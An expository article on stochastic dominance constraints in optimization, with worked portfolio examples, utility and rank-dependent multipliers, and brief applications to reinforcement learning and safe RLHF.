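# Stochastic dominance constraints in optimization and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning

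## What a stochastic dominance constraint requires

Stochastic dominance compares two uncertain outcomes by their whole probability distributions instead of by a summary such as the average. In an optimization problem, a stochastic dominance constraint requires the distribution of a decision's outcomes to be at least as good as that of a chosen benchmark. Among the decisions that meet this constraint, the optimizer picks the one that does best on some other objective, usually the mean. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Optimization with stochastic dominance constraints*, introduced problems of this kind, derived the conditions that an optimal solution must meet, and used a portfolio of assets as an example.

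*Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Dai, Xue and colleagues, 2023) traces the stochastic dominance comparison to statistical work of 1947 and 1955. Economists took it up in the 1960s and 1970s to describe choices under risk. Researchers have since applied the constraint in finance, supply chains and reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards how to act.

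### Why the mean is not enough

An investor splits money between a safe asset and a risky one, and there are three equally likely scenarios. The safe asset pays 2 in every scenario, and the risky asset pays 0, 3 and 6. If the share in the risky asset is w, the investor receives 2 − 2w, 2 + w and 2 + 4w, with a mean of 2 + w. An investor who cares only about the mean sets w = 1 and accepts a one-in-three chance of getting nothing. If the risky payoffs were −30, 3 and 36, their mean would still be 3, so this investor would still put everything in the risky asset. In general, maximizing the expected value alone gives a larger value at the expense of higher risk (Dentcheva and Yi, 2025, *Relaxation of stochastic dominance constraints via optimal mass transport*).

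One standard remedy is to penalize risk by maximizing the mean minus λ times some measure of spread, where λ is a weight that the investor picks. Harry Markowitz's portfolio model uses the variance. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (2001), in *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models*, object that such scores cannot represent the full range of risk-averse preferences, and that with the usual measures of spread they can select "obviously inferior solutions". For example, compare a sure payment of 1 with a coin flip that pays 1 or 3. The coin flip has mean 2 and variance 1, so it scores 2 − λ, while the sure payment scores 1. Any λ above 1 therefore selects the sure payment, even though the coin flip never pays less and pays 3 half the time.

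Another remedy is a chance constraint, which sets a level that the outcome must reach with some minimum probability. If the investor demands at least 2 with probability at least two thirds, the all-risky portfolio passes, because it pays 3 or 6 in two scenarios out of three. It would also pass if the 0 became −100, because the chance constraint, like the score, controls only one number computed from the distribution and doesn't limit the loss in the remaining scenario.

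### Two kinds of dominance

A dominance constraint controls the distribution at every level at once. Let X and Y be two random outcomes, with more being better. X dominates Y in the first order if

P(X ≤ t) ≤ P(Y ≤ t) for every threshold t.

Whatever level anyone cares about, X is no more likely than Y to end up at or below it. X dominates Y in the second order if

E[max(t − X, 0)] ≤ E[max(t − Y, 0)] for every threshold t.

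The quantity E[max(t − X, 0)] is the expected shortfall of X below t, or the average amount by which X falls short of t, counting zero when it does not. (In finance, the phrase means an average over the worst cases.) This quantity equals the area under the curve P(X ≤ s) for all s up to t, which links first-order and second-order dominance. First-order dominance compares the curves point by point, while second-order dominance compares the areas accumulated up to each t, so it allows X to be worse over some range if X has already gained enough at lower values.

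First-order dominance holds exactly when every decision-maker who prefers more to less ranks X at least as high as Y. Second-order dominance holds exactly when every such decision-maker who is also risk-averse does so, where "risk-averse" means that each further unit of outcome adds no more to the person's utility than the one before. First-order dominance therefore implies second-order dominance, but not the reverse. Integrating the curve again gives third and higher orders, each easier to satisfy than the last, but most work on constraints uses the first two.

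Neither order can rank every pair of outcomes. If some of the relevant decision-makers prefer X and others prefer Y, neither dominates the other. This would be a problem for a method that had to choose the best decision by dominance alone, but a constraint only has to determine which decisions dominate the benchmark. The objective then chooses among them.

### The general problem

Written out, the problem is:

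maximize f(z) subject to G(z, ξ) dominating Y, with z in Z.

Here z is the decision, Z is the set of available decisions, ξ is the random part of the world (such as asset returns or demand), and G(z, ξ) is the outcome of z once ξ is known. Y is the benchmark, a random outcome chosen in advance. The objective f is often the mean of G(z, ξ), but Dentcheva and Yi also allow it to be a measure of risk. It can also be a cost largely unrelated to the constrained outcome.

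A stochastic dominance constraint is an infinite family of constraints, one for each threshold. Dentcheva, Henrion and Ruszczyński, in *Stability and Sensitivity of Optimization Problems with First Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, write the first-order version as a continuum of chance constraints. For every level t, the probability that the decision's outcome reaches t must be at least the probability that the benchmark Y reaches t. The investor in the last example had to choose a level (2) and a probability (two thirds), and could have defended other choices equally well. A dominance constraint covers every level, and the benchmark supplies the probability for each. The second-order version requires the average of the worst fraction p of outcomes, known as conditional value-at-risk, to be no lower than the benchmark's for every p. The investor does not have to write down a utility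 function either, although solving the problem produces one.

### The example worked through

The investor's benchmark pays 1, 2 and 3 in the three scenarios. Its mean is 2, the same as the safe asset's.

For second-order dominance it is enough to check the thresholds 1, 2 and 3. Between those points the benchmark's expected shortfall is a straight line in t, while the portfolio's is convex, and a convex curve that lies on or below a line at both ends of a stretch lies on or below it all the way along. Below 1 the benchmark has no shortfall, and a portfolio with none at 1 has none lower down. Above 3 the benchmark's shortfall grows one for one with t, which is as fast as any shortfall can grow. The expected shortfalls are:

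| Threshold | Benchmark | w = 0 | w = 1/4 | w = 1/2 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 | 5/6 | 1 |

At threshold 1 the benchmark never falls short, so the portfolio's worst payoff, 2 − 2w, must be at least 1, which gives w ≤ 1/2. At threshold 2 the portfolio falls short only in the first scenario, by 2w. Its expected shortfall, 2w/3, must be at most the benchmark's 1/3, which again gives w ≤ 1/2. At threshold 3 the portfolio's three shortfalls add up to 3 − 3w when w is at most 1/4, and to 2 + w when w is larger. Neither total exceeds the benchmark's 3 for any w up to 1, so this threshold adds no restriction. Second-order dominance therefore allows every w from 0 to 1/2.

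First-order dominance is quicker to check, because with equally likely scenarios we can rank both sets of payoffs from worst to best and compare them rank by rank. The worst payoffs require 2 − 2w ≥ 1, so w ≤ 1/2. The middle payoffs require 2 + w ≥ 2, which always holds. The best payoffs require 2 + 4w ≥ 3, so w ≥ 1/4. First-order dominance therefore allows w from 1/4 to 1/2.

First-order dominance, the stricter order, rejects the safe asset because it lacks the benchmark's chance of paying 3. Suppose someone owes 3 tomorrow and anything less is useless to them. The benchmark gives this person a one-in-three chance of paying the debt, and the safe asset gives none. They prefer more to less, so first-order dominance has to respect their ranking, but they are not risk-averse, so second-order dominance can ignore it. In terms of thresholds, the safe asset always pays 2 or less, while the benchmark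 does so only two thirds of the time.

The mean, 2 + w, rises with w, so the best permitted choice under either order is w = 1/2. Its payoffs are 1, 2.5 and 4, with a mean of 2.5. The unconstrained choice, w = 1, has payoffs of 0, 3 and 6, with a mean of 3. The constraint therefore lowers the mean by 0.5 but ensures that the investor's worst payoff is no lower than the benchmark's. The permitted values of w form an interval under both orders here, but in larger problems the first-order set can have gaps.

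Maximizing a mean-risk score does not give the same result as a dominance constraint. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show that such a score avoids the problem with variance if it measures risk by the semideviation, which is the expected shortfall below the outcome's own mean, and keeps λ at 1 or less. If X dominates Y in the second order, then X has at least as high a mean and at least as high a value of the mean minus the semideviation. The converse does not hold. In the example, the portfolio's semideviation is exactly w, so its mean minus its semideviation is 2 for every share, while the benchmark's figure is 2 − 1/3. Every portfolio therefore passes this test, including the one that pays nothing a third of the time. Maximizing the score 2 + w − λw gives w = 1 for any λ below 1 and w = 0 for any λ above 1, and at λ = 1 all shares tie, so no value of λ singles out w = 1/2. Dai and colleagues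 make the general point that mean-risk surrogates give only a necessary condition for dominance.

Only the distributions enter the constraint, as Dentcheva and colleagues note. If the benchmark paid 3, 2 and 1 in the three scenarios instead of 1, 2 and 3, its distribution would be the same and nothing above would change. But at w = 1/2 the investor would then receive 1 in the first scenario, where the benchmark would pay 3. An investor who must not trail the benchmark in any scenario needs a much stricter constraint.

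### Where the benchmark comes from

The benchmark Y alone determines how much risk the model tolerates. The example shows how much this matters by comparing three benchmarks with the same mean of 2 and different spreads.

| Benchmark | Second order allows | First order allows | Best w | Mean at best w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 0 only | 0 only | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 to 1/2 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
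| 0, 2, 4 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 to 1 | 1 | 3 |

The investor, the assets and the objective are the same in every row. A riskless benchmark forces the investor to hold only the safe asset, while a benchmark that itself risks a payoff of 0 allows the portfolio that the constraint was supposed to prevent. If the benchmark pays 2, 2 and 3, no portfolio satisfies the constraint, because the worst payoff must be at least 2, which forces w = 0, and the safe asset's payoff never reaches 3.

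In finance, the benchmark can be a reference portfolio or a market index, as Dai and colleagues mention, or an investor's current holdings. If the benchmark is one of the available decisions, the problem always has at least one solution, the benchmark itself, because every outcome dominates itself. The same reasoning applies when the benchmark is an existing policy, meaning a rule for acting that is already in use. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) treats language models trained on human feedback and works with costs, where lower is better. It replaces a limit on the average cost of the model's harmful answers with the requirement that the new policy be no more likely than a reference policy to produce answers above any given cost. The paper argues that an average limit is often inadequate where the rare and very costly answers are the ones that matter.

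Sometimes the benchmark comes from the problem itself. In one application from Dai and colleagues, a planner assigns regional demand to warehouses at the lowest expected transport cost, and each warehouse's uncertain supply must dominate the demand routed to it. The planner chooses the dominated side of the comparison, the routed demand, and takes the supply as given.

Dentcheva and Yi note that there is often no natural benchmark when a decision has a second stage, in which someone reacts to what has happened. Choosing one is harder still when decisions follow one another over many periods and the benchmark has to be a whole process. In radiation therapy, the planner can describe an ideal distribution, but it may be unattainable. They propose choosing the decision whose distribution is closest to the set of distributions that dominate the ideal. This is reasonable, but an investor or doctor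 who accepts it gives up the guarantee of dominance, and how much of that guarantee remains depends on how far the ideal was from being attainable.

### Decisions that unfold over time

In the general problem, z can also be a policy for making decisions step by step. The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, which makes the state, in the words of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), "a sufficient summary of the past". A policy gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, r₀ + r₁ + r₂ and so on. For tasks with no natural end, *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount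 factor γ, between 0 and 1, keeps the total finite. For example, with rewards no larger than 1 and γ = 0.9, the return cannot exceed 10. The same policy can yield a different return each time it runs, because the moves between states are random and the policy's choices often are too. The classical objective is the mean return. A dominance constraint compares the distribution of the return with that of a reference policy.

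## Utility functions as the multipliers of a second-order constraint

The utility function found by solving the investor's problem is the constraint's multiplier, meaning the rate of a charge that can replace the constraint. Suppose a factory maximizes profit while emitting at most 100 tonnes of a pollutant. Instead of setting a limit, a regulator could charge k for every tonne above 100 and pay k for every tonne below. At the right k, the factory's best profit after the charge equals its best profit under the limit. Profit minus the charge is the Lagrangian, and that k is the multiplier. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński showed that the multiplier of a second-order dominance constraint is a risk-averse utility function rather than a single number.

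### From thresholds to a utility function

With the thresholds limited to a bounded interval [a, b], which the theorem below needs, the constraint reads:

E[max(t − G(z, ξ), 0)] ≤ E[max(t − Y, 0)] for every t in [a, b].

The inequality at each threshold gets a non-negative price. Since there is a continuum of thresholds, the prices form a measure μ, which can put a lump of price on a single threshold or spread it over a range. Subtracting the priced violations from the objective gives the Lagrangian:

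f(z) − ∫ ( E[max(t − G(z, ξ), 0)] − E[max(t − Y, 0)] ) dμ(t).

This formula averages over scenarios first, for a fixed threshold, and then adds up over thresholds. Shortfalls are never negative, so the order makes no difference, and we can add up over thresholds first, for a fixed outcome x. Define

u(x) = −∫ max(t − x, 0) dμ(t).

The Lagrangian then becomes

L(z, u) = f(z) + E[u(G(z, ξ))] − E[u(Y)].

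For a single threshold t, the function −max(t − x, 0) rises with slope 1 until x reaches t, then stays at zero. It is nondecreasing and concave, and so is any sum u of such functions weighted by non-negative multipliers. The slope of u at x is the total weight on the thresholds above x. More thresholds lie above a low outcome than a high one, so an extra unit is worth more at the low outcome, as risk aversion requires. If the thresholds lie in [a, b], u is a straight line below a and zero above b.

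Conversely, any concave nondecreasing function with that behaviour at the two ends comes from some measure, whose weight on a threshold is the amount by which the function's slope drops there. Haskell and Jain (2018) argue this in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* by approximating the function with the minimum of finitely many straight lines that lie on or above it. Each such minimum is a finite sum of weighted shortfall functions, and using more lines brings it as close to the function as one likes.

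When f is the mean, f(z) + E[u(G(z, ξ))] is the expected value of x + u(x), where x = G(z, ξ). Since E[u(Y)] does not depend on the decision, maximizing the Lagrangian is then ordinary expected-utility maximization. In *Dynamic Risk-Averse Optimization*, Ruszczyński (2014) describes expected-utility models as Lagrangian relaxations of the dominance-constrained problem, meaning versions that drop the constraint and penalize violations of it in the objective.

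### The theorem and its conditions

The theorem assumes convexity and strict feasibility. Convexity means that Z is a convex set and that both f and the outcome G(·, ξ) in every scenario are concave in z. The expected shortfall at each threshold is then convex in z. Strict feasibility means that some decision in Z has a strictly smaller expected shortfall than the benchmark at every threshold in [a, b]. Ruszczyński calls this the uniform dominance condition.

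Under these conditions, if ẑ is optimal, there is a concave nondecreasing u such that

1. ẑ maximizes L(z, u) over Z, and
2. E[u(G(ẑ, ξ))] = E[u(Y)].

Conversely, if ẑ maximizes L(z, u) for some u of this kind and satisfies both the dominance constraint and the equality in condition 2, then ẑ is optimal.

The proof of the converse uses neither convexity nor strict feasibility. Let z be any decision that meets the constraint. Its outcome has at least as much expected utility as Y under every risk-averse utility function, so f(z) ≤ f(z) + E[u(G(z, ξ))] − E[u(Y)] = L(z, u). Since ẑ maximizes L(·, u), we have L(z, u) ≤ L(ẑ, u), which equals f(ẑ) by condition 2.

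Proving that a multiplier exists requires both convexity and a strictly feasible decision. Each decision has a record consisting of its objective value and its slack at each threshold, where slack is the benchmark's shortfall minus the decision's. Convexity makes the set of all records, together with everything worse, a convex set. A hyperplane can then separate this set from the records that would beat the optimum while keeping every slack non-negative. Its coefficients on the slacks give the multipliers. If its coefficient on the objective were zero, the multipliers would not measure trade-offs between the objective and the constraint, but a strictly feasible decision rules this out.

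Even in a convex problem, a multiplier may not exist if no decision beats the benchmark. Suppose the decision z lies between 0 and 1, its outcome is −z² for certain, the objective to maximize is f(z) = z, and the benchmark is a certain 0. Only z = 0 meets the constraint. A utility function u can be a multiplier only if z = 0 maximizes z + u(−z²) − u(0). If the slope of u just below zero is k, a small z gains z and loses about kz², so any positive z well below 1/k does better than 0. Such a z exists however large k is, so no utility function works.

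The theorem also explains why the thresholds are restricted to an interval. On a closed, bounded interval, the smallest gap between a strictly feasible decision's expected shortfall and the benchmark's is above zero. Over the whole real line, the gap disappears at the lower end. If the benchmark never pays less than 1, its expected shortfall is zero at every threshold up to 1, and no decision can have a smaller one. Even if the benchmark has no lowest payoff, both shortfalls shrink to zero as t falls, so the gap does too. At the upper end, the gap tends to the difference between the two means, so it stays above zero if the decision has a higher mean than the benchmark. But the multiplier for an unbounded range of thresholds need not be a measure, since some of its weight can lie "at infinity", and the step from μ to u then fails. Haskell and Jain, who keep their thresholds on an interval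 [a, b], write that admitting all of them "would lead to major technical difficulties".

They also point out that imposing the constraint only on [a, b] is equivalent to imposing it everywhere if [a, b] contains every possible value of the benchmark. But such an interval starts at or below the benchmark's worst outcome, where strict feasibility fails. The investor's benchmark pays 1, 2 or 3, so a must be above 1 for the second condition to hold. With [1.5, 3], the portfolio with w = 1/4 is strictly feasible, and the best share is still 1/2.

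In other problems, the higher starting point matters. The benchmark's expected shortfall below 1.5 is 1/6. A decision that pays 10 with probability 29/30 and −3.5 with probability 1/30 has the same expected shortfall below 1.5 and satisfies the constraint at every threshold from 1.5 to 3. It doesn't dominate the benchmark, which never pays less than 1. Starting the interval at 1.01 would limit the probability of the −3.5 payoff to about 1 in 1,350. The constraint therefore allows rare, large losses, but the maximum probability of a given loss falls as the interval's lower end a approaches the benchmark's worst outcome.

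This compromise is unnecessary when there are finitely many scenarios and the outcomes are linear in z, as in the investor's problem. Linear programming duality then guarantees a multiplier even without strict feasibility.

Later work extended this result. *Optimality and duality theory for stochastic optimization problems with nonlinear dominance constraints* (2004) develops optimality conditions through what it calls a splitting approach and uses them to build decomposition methods. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Inverse stochastic dominance constraints and rank dependent expected utility theory*, proved that the multipliers are rank-dependent utility functions when the constraint is written in terms of the worst fraction p of outcomes. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2025), in *Subdifferentials of Convex Operators Valued in the Space of Integrable Functions*, derived conditions in terms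 of subgradients, which are the possible slopes of a convex function at a kink. Their results also cover decisions made with partial information.

### The investor's multiplier

At w = 1/2 the portfolio pays 1, 2.5 and 4, and the benchmark pays 1, 2 and 3. For any threshold t between 1 and 2, only the lowest payoff falls short. It is 1 for both, so both expected shortfalls are (t − 1)/3 and the constraint binds. Above 2 the benchmark's middle payoff falls short too, and the constraint has slack.

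Put the whole price, k, on threshold 2, so that u(x) = −k·max(2 − x, 0). The portfolio's expected shortfall below 2 is 2w/3 and the benchmark's is 1/3, so

L = 2 + w − 2kw/3 + k/3.

Each extra unit of w adds 1 to the mean and costs 2k/3, and the two balance at k = 1.5. The multiplier is therefore

u(x) = −1.5·max(2 − x, 0).

With this multiplier, L equals 2.5 for every w, and 2.5 is also the best mean the constraint allows. Other multipliers give a higher maximum, 2.67 at k = 1 (where w = 1 is best) and 3 at k = 3 (where w = 0 is best). By duality, the maximum of the Lagrangian for any admissible u is an upper bound on the optimal value of the constrained problem, and the lowest of these bounds equals that value.

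An agent who maximizes the expected value of x + u(x) gets 2 from every portfolio, so condition 2 is needed to determine the solution. It requires E[u] for the portfolio, which is −w, to equal E[u(Y)], which is −0.5, so w = 1/2. The utility function would be enough if the Lagrangian had a single maximizer, but linear problems like this one usually have ties at the optimal multiplier.

The multiplier u predicts how much the optimal mean would gain from a different benchmark, but in general this prediction is only an upper bound. If the benchmark's worst payoff drops from 1 to 0.9, the term −E[u(Y)] rises by 1.5 × 0.1/3 = 0.05. The constraint then allows w = 0.55, and the mean rises from 2.5 to 2.55, as predicted. If the benchmark's middle payoff drops from 2 to 1.9 instead, u again predicts a gain of 0.05, but the actual gain is zero because the worst payoff still limits w to 1/2. Dentcheva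 and colleagues derive similar upper and lower bounds for first-order constraints in terms of the multipliers.

Threshold 2 was an arbitrary choice. Any way of distributing a total weight of 1.5 over the thresholds between 1 and 2 gives an equally valid multiplier, such as −1.5·max(1.5 − x, 0). These multipliers work equally well for the portfolio problem but can lead to different choices elsewhere. For example, suppose two agents can choose between a sure 2 and a coin flip that pays 1.5 or 2.8. The agent with all the weight on threshold 2 values the coin flip at 1.775 and refuses it, while the agent with all the weight on 1.5 values it at 2.15 and accepts.

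Threshold 1 is a special case because the benchmark has no shortfall there, so strict feasibility fails and the valid multipliers have no upper bound. Any multiplier k of at least 1.5 at this threshold is valid, and for k above 1.5 the agent strictly prefers w = 1/2 to every other share.

### Whether the function describes a preference

The theorem is useful in practice because nobody has to supply a utility function beforehand. Expected-utility theory proves from axioms that one exists, but Ruszczyński notes that such functions are difficult to elicit in practice. Haskell and Jain likewise say that choosing one to represent a risk-averse decision-maker takes considerable information. A benchmark is easier to choose. The members of an investment committee can probably agree that the new portfolio should be no worse than the current one, even if they could never agree on a utility function.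 Solving the problem with the current portfolio as the benchmark then also gives them a utility function under which the chosen portfolio is optimal.

It is tempting to read that function as the decision-maker's own attitude to risk, now made explicit. The example gives several reasons not to. These are the multipliers with the price on threshold 2 for the three benchmarks compared earlier:

| Benchmark | Best w | Valid k in u(x) = −k·max(2 − x, 0) |
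|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 1.5 or more |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 0 to 1.5 |

The riskless benchmark is compatible with any risk aversion k ≥ 1.5, and the riskiest is compatible with k = 0, which is no risk aversion. Because k = 1.5 is valid in all three rows, the same utility function accompanies three different portfolios. The function gives only the rate at which shortfall trades against the mean.

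That rate, k, depends on which assets are available. If the risky asset instead pays −2, 3 and 8, its mean is still 3 but its worst payoff is lower. The portfolio now pays 2 − 4w, 2 + w and 2 + 6w, and keeping the worst payoff at 1 or more requires w ≤ 1/4. An extra unit of w still adds 1 to the mean but now adds 4/3 to the expected shortfall below 2, so k falls to 0.75. Judged by the multiplier, the investor is half as risk-averse when offered the riskier asset. An investor who had the old utility function, with k = 1.5, would now put everything in the safe asset, while the dominance constraint leads to w = 1/4 and a mean of 2.25. Increasing the best payoff, with nothing else changed, raises k.

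Unlike a stable preference, the multiplier u can change when the options change, so it would be a mistake to take u from one problem and use it in another. Within its own problem, u shows the outcome levels at which the constraint greatly worsens the optimal objective value. A committee that finds a very steep penalty at some level can ask whether it meant the benchmark to be so demanding there.

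In every problem, the constraint requires z to be at least as good as the benchmark under every risk-averse utility function. Dai and colleagues interpret the Lagrangian as a robust optimization over all such functions. The decision-maker picks z to maximize L(z, u), and an opponent then picks u to minimize it. If z falls short of the benchmark at some threshold, the opponent can increase the penalty there without limit and drive L to minus infinity. If z dominates the benchmark, the opponent can do no better than u = 0, which leaves f(z). Some algorithms solve the problem by playing this game and searching over u.

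### First-order constraints

The same derivation partly carries over to first-order dominance, where the inequalities compare the probabilities of reaching each level t. The multiplier on each inequality becomes a bonus added whenever the outcome reaches t. The bonuses add up to a nondecreasing step function, which need not be concave. *Semi-infinite probabilistic optimization* identifies the multipliers of first-order constraints with piecewise constant nondecreasing utility functions. The debtor who owes 3 tomorrow has a utility function of this shape.

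In the investor's problem, a bonus of 1.5 for payoffs of at least 1 is a valid first-order multiplier. For w up to 1/2, the investor always gets the bonus, and L is 2 + w. For larger w, the worst payoff earns no bonus, and L is 2 + w − 0.5. L therefore rises to 2.5 at w = 1/2, drops to 2 just past that point, and rises back to 2.5 at w = 1. The two-line proof still applies, since it only needs w = 1/2 to be a maximizer of L that meets the constraint and satisfies condition 2. But a method that increases L by changing w in small steps could start at w = 0.6 and end at w = 1, which violates the constraint.

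The proof that a multiplier exists does not carry over to first-order constraints, because it relies on convexity. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2004), in *Convexification of Stochastic Ordering*, give a two-scenario example where convexity fails. Y pays −1 in one scenario and 1 in the other, with equal probability. Y and −Y have the same distribution, so both dominate Y in the first order. Their average always pays 0, so it never reaches 1 and does not dominate Y in the first order. It does dominate Y in the second order, because the set of outcomes that do so is always convex.

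Dentcheva and colleagues' theorem for first-order constraints is correspondingly weaker. It requires probabilities that vary smoothly with the decision, and a strict-feasibility condition on their linear approximation around the solution. Here the thresholds must be bounded on both sides, within [a, b], because the probability of reaching t tends to 1 for very low t and to 0 for very high t, whatever the decision. Under these conditions, a local optimum has a nondecreasing multiplier satisfying condition 2, and the Lagrangian meets the first-order condition for an optimum there, meaning that no small permitted move improves it to first order. The theorem does not guarantee that the solution maximizes the Lagrangian.

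For the converse, Dentcheva and colleagues add assumptions that make the set of permitted decisions convex. They require a well-behaved objective and outcome function, and a condition on the probability density of the random data, which the normal distribution satisfies. Even then, the Lagrangian can have several local maxima. A solver for a first-order problem therefore cannot simply maximize expected utility with the right multipliers, and has to handle the non-convex constraint in some other way.

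## The quantile form, conditional value-at-risk and rank-dependent utility

The multiplier in the last section is a utility function because the constraint compares shortfalls at fixed thresholds. We can also write the same constraint to compare outcomes at fixed ranks, from worst to best. In this form, it limits conditional value-at-risk at every level, and its multiplier puts weights on ranks.

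### From thresholds to ranks

Write q_X(p) for the quantile function of X, which gives the outcome at the p-th position from the bottom. The investor's benchmark pays 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, so its quantile function is 1 up to p = 1/3, 2 from there to 2/3, and 3 above that. Adding up the quantiles from the bottom gives

S_X(p) = ∫₀ᵖ q_X(s) ds.

X dominates Y in the second order exactly when S_X(p) ≥ S_Y(p) for every p from 0 to 1. The integral S_X(1) is the mean of X.

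Economists call S_X the absolute or generalized Lorenz curve. Dividing it by the mean gives the ordinary Lorenz curve, which shows what share of a country's income goes to its poorest tenth, fifth or half. *Inference for Inverse Stochastic Dominance* (2013) describes the counterpart of risk aversion in that field, where one income distribution dominates another when every social evaluation function that increases with incomes and decreases with inequality ranks the first at least as high as the second.

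The threshold and rank forms are equivalent because of a formula that Ogryczak and Opolska-Rutkowska (2004), in *On Mean-Risk Models Consistent with Stochastic Dominance*, take from earlier work by Ogryczak and Ruszczyński:

S_X(p) = max over t of ( pt − E[max(t − X, 0)] ).

Raising t slightly adds p per unit to the first term and P(X ≤ t) per unit to the expected shortfall. The two balance when t is the p-quantile, and the difference is then the sum of the outcomes below it. If the expected shortfall of X is no larger than that of Y at every t, then by the formula S_X(p) is at least S_Y(p) at every p. The converse holds because the expected shortfall below t is also the maximum over p of pt − S_X(p).

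Dividing S_X(p) by p gives the average of the worst fraction p of outcomes, called the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level p. The benchmark's CVaR is 1 at level 1/3, 1.5 at level 2/3 and 2 at level 1. A single CVaR constraint requires choosing a level, and Martin, Lyskawinski and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastically Dominant Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describe that choice as unresolved in reinforcement learning. They instead compare the returns of candidate actions at every level. In their recent work on subgradients, Dentcheva and Ruszczyński study a wider class of problems, with a constraint on a possibly different risk measure for each number t in an interval.

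### Adding up the smallest outcomes

When X and Y each have n equally likely outcomes, both curves are straight lines between the levels 1/n, 2/n and so on, so it is enough to compare them at those n levels. X then dominates Y in the second order exactly when, for every j from 1 to n, the sum of the j smallest outcomes of X is at least the sum of the j smallest outcomes of Y. Martin and colleagues apply this test to equally weighted samples of an agent's returns.

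The investor's portfolio pays 2 − 2w, 2 + w and 2 + 4w, already in order from worst to best. The sums are:

| Sum of | Benchmark | w = 0 | w = 1/4 | w = 1/2 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The smallest | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The two smallest | 3 | 4 | 3.75 | 3.5 | 3 |
| All three | 6 | 6 | 6.75 | 7.5 | 9 |

For a share w, the three conditions are 2 − 2w ≥ 1, 4 − w ≥ 3 and 6 + 3w ≥ 6. The first requires w ≤ 1/2, and the other two hold for every share from 0 to 1. The permitted shares therefore run from 0 to 1/2, the same range that the thresholds gave.

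The test depends on equal probabilities. In Dentcheva and Ruszczyński's paper on inverse dominance constraints, the problem is numerically tractable for discrete distributions with equally probable outcomes. Otherwise the levels to check depend on the decision. Suppose two scenarios have probabilities 1/4 and 3/4. The decision's curve bends at p = 1/4 if the decision does worse in the first scenario and at p = 3/4 if it does worse in the second, and we don't know which case applies before solving the problem. The threshold form avoids this difficulty because the thresholds to check are the benchmark's payoffs, which are fixed.

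### The multiplier as weights on ranks

Now put a non-negative price on the constraint at each level p. A price on level p multiplies S_X(p), which contains every quantile up to p. The quantile at position s therefore collects all the prices on levels at or above s. Call this total v′(s). It cannot rise as s rises, because fewer levels lie above a high position than above a low one. So v′ is the slope of a concave nondecreasing function v on the interval from 0 to 1, and the Lagrangian is

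L(z, v) = f(z) + ∫ q_G(p) v′(p) dp − ∫ q_Y(p) v′(p) dp,

where q_G is the quantile function of the decision's outcome G(z, ξ) and both integrals run from 0 to 1.

Dentcheva and Ruszczyński call v a rank-dependent utility function, and prove that the optimality conditions keep their earlier form with v in place of u. The optimal decision maximizes L(z, v), and at the optimum the two integrals are equal. Rank-dependent utility functions generalize those in Yaari's dual theory of choice (1987). Expected-utility theory transforms only the outcomes, whereas Yaari's theory transforms only the probabilities, so that the weight on an outcome depends on its rank.

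For the investor, only the first of the three sums binds at w = 1/2, so the price must sit on p = 1/3. With price k there,

L = 2 + w + k(2 − 2w)/3 − k/3.

This is the same expression as in the utility form, so k is again 1.5. The slope v′ is 1.5 for the worst third of outcomes and zero for the rest. The mean itself gives every rank a weight of 1, so the worst payoff has a total weight of 2.5 and the other two have a weight of 1 each. As in the utility form, every share w then scores the same:

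(2.5(2 − 2w) + (2 + w) + (2 + 4w)) / 3 = 3.

The equality condition again settles the tie at w = 1/2, this time by requiring the portfolio's worst payoff to match the benchmark's.

The rank form has some advantages here over the threshold form. The portfolio with w = 1/4 beats the benchmark strictly on all three sums, so strict feasibility holds without excluding any rank, and 1.5 is the only valid multiplier. In the threshold form, strict feasibility failed at threshold 1, and many different utility functions were valid. The rank multiplier puts zero weight on the middle rank, so it correctly predicts no gain when the benchmark's middle payoff drops from 2 to 1.9, whereas the utility function with its multiplier on threshold 2 predicted a gain of 0.05. For general distributions the advantage disappears, because both integrals shrink to zero as p does, and strict feasibility is only possible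 on levels bounded away from zero.

### Two agents with the same optimal portfolio

The utility u(x) = −1.5·max(2 − x, 0) and the rank weights 2.5, 1 and 1 support the same portfolio, but agents that used them in other problems would behave differently. The comparison below again uses the choice between a sure 2 and a coin flip that pays 1.5 or 2.8. The first agent maximizes the expected value of x + u(x). The second uses the rank weights, divided by their average of 1.5 so that a sure payment is worth its own amount.

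| Choice | Utility: sure payment | Utility: coin flip | Ranks: sure payment | Ranks: coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, or 1.5 and 2.8 | 2 | 1.775 | 2 | 1.93 |
| The same with 10 added to every payoff | 12 | 12.15 | 12 | 11.93 |
| The first choice, but with a 50% chance of getting 0 instead | −0.5 | −0.61 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Both agents refuse the original coin flip. When every payoff rises by 10, the first agent accepts, because it avoids risk only when a payoff can fall below 2, and now none can. The second agent still refuses, because its weights depend on the payoffs' ranks, which have not changed. In the last row, both options include the same chance of getting 0. This adds the same amount to the value of each, so the first agent keeps its original preference. The second agent now prefers the coin flip. The zeros fill the whole worst third of outcomes, so the payoffs of 1.5, 2 and 2.8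 all have the same weight.

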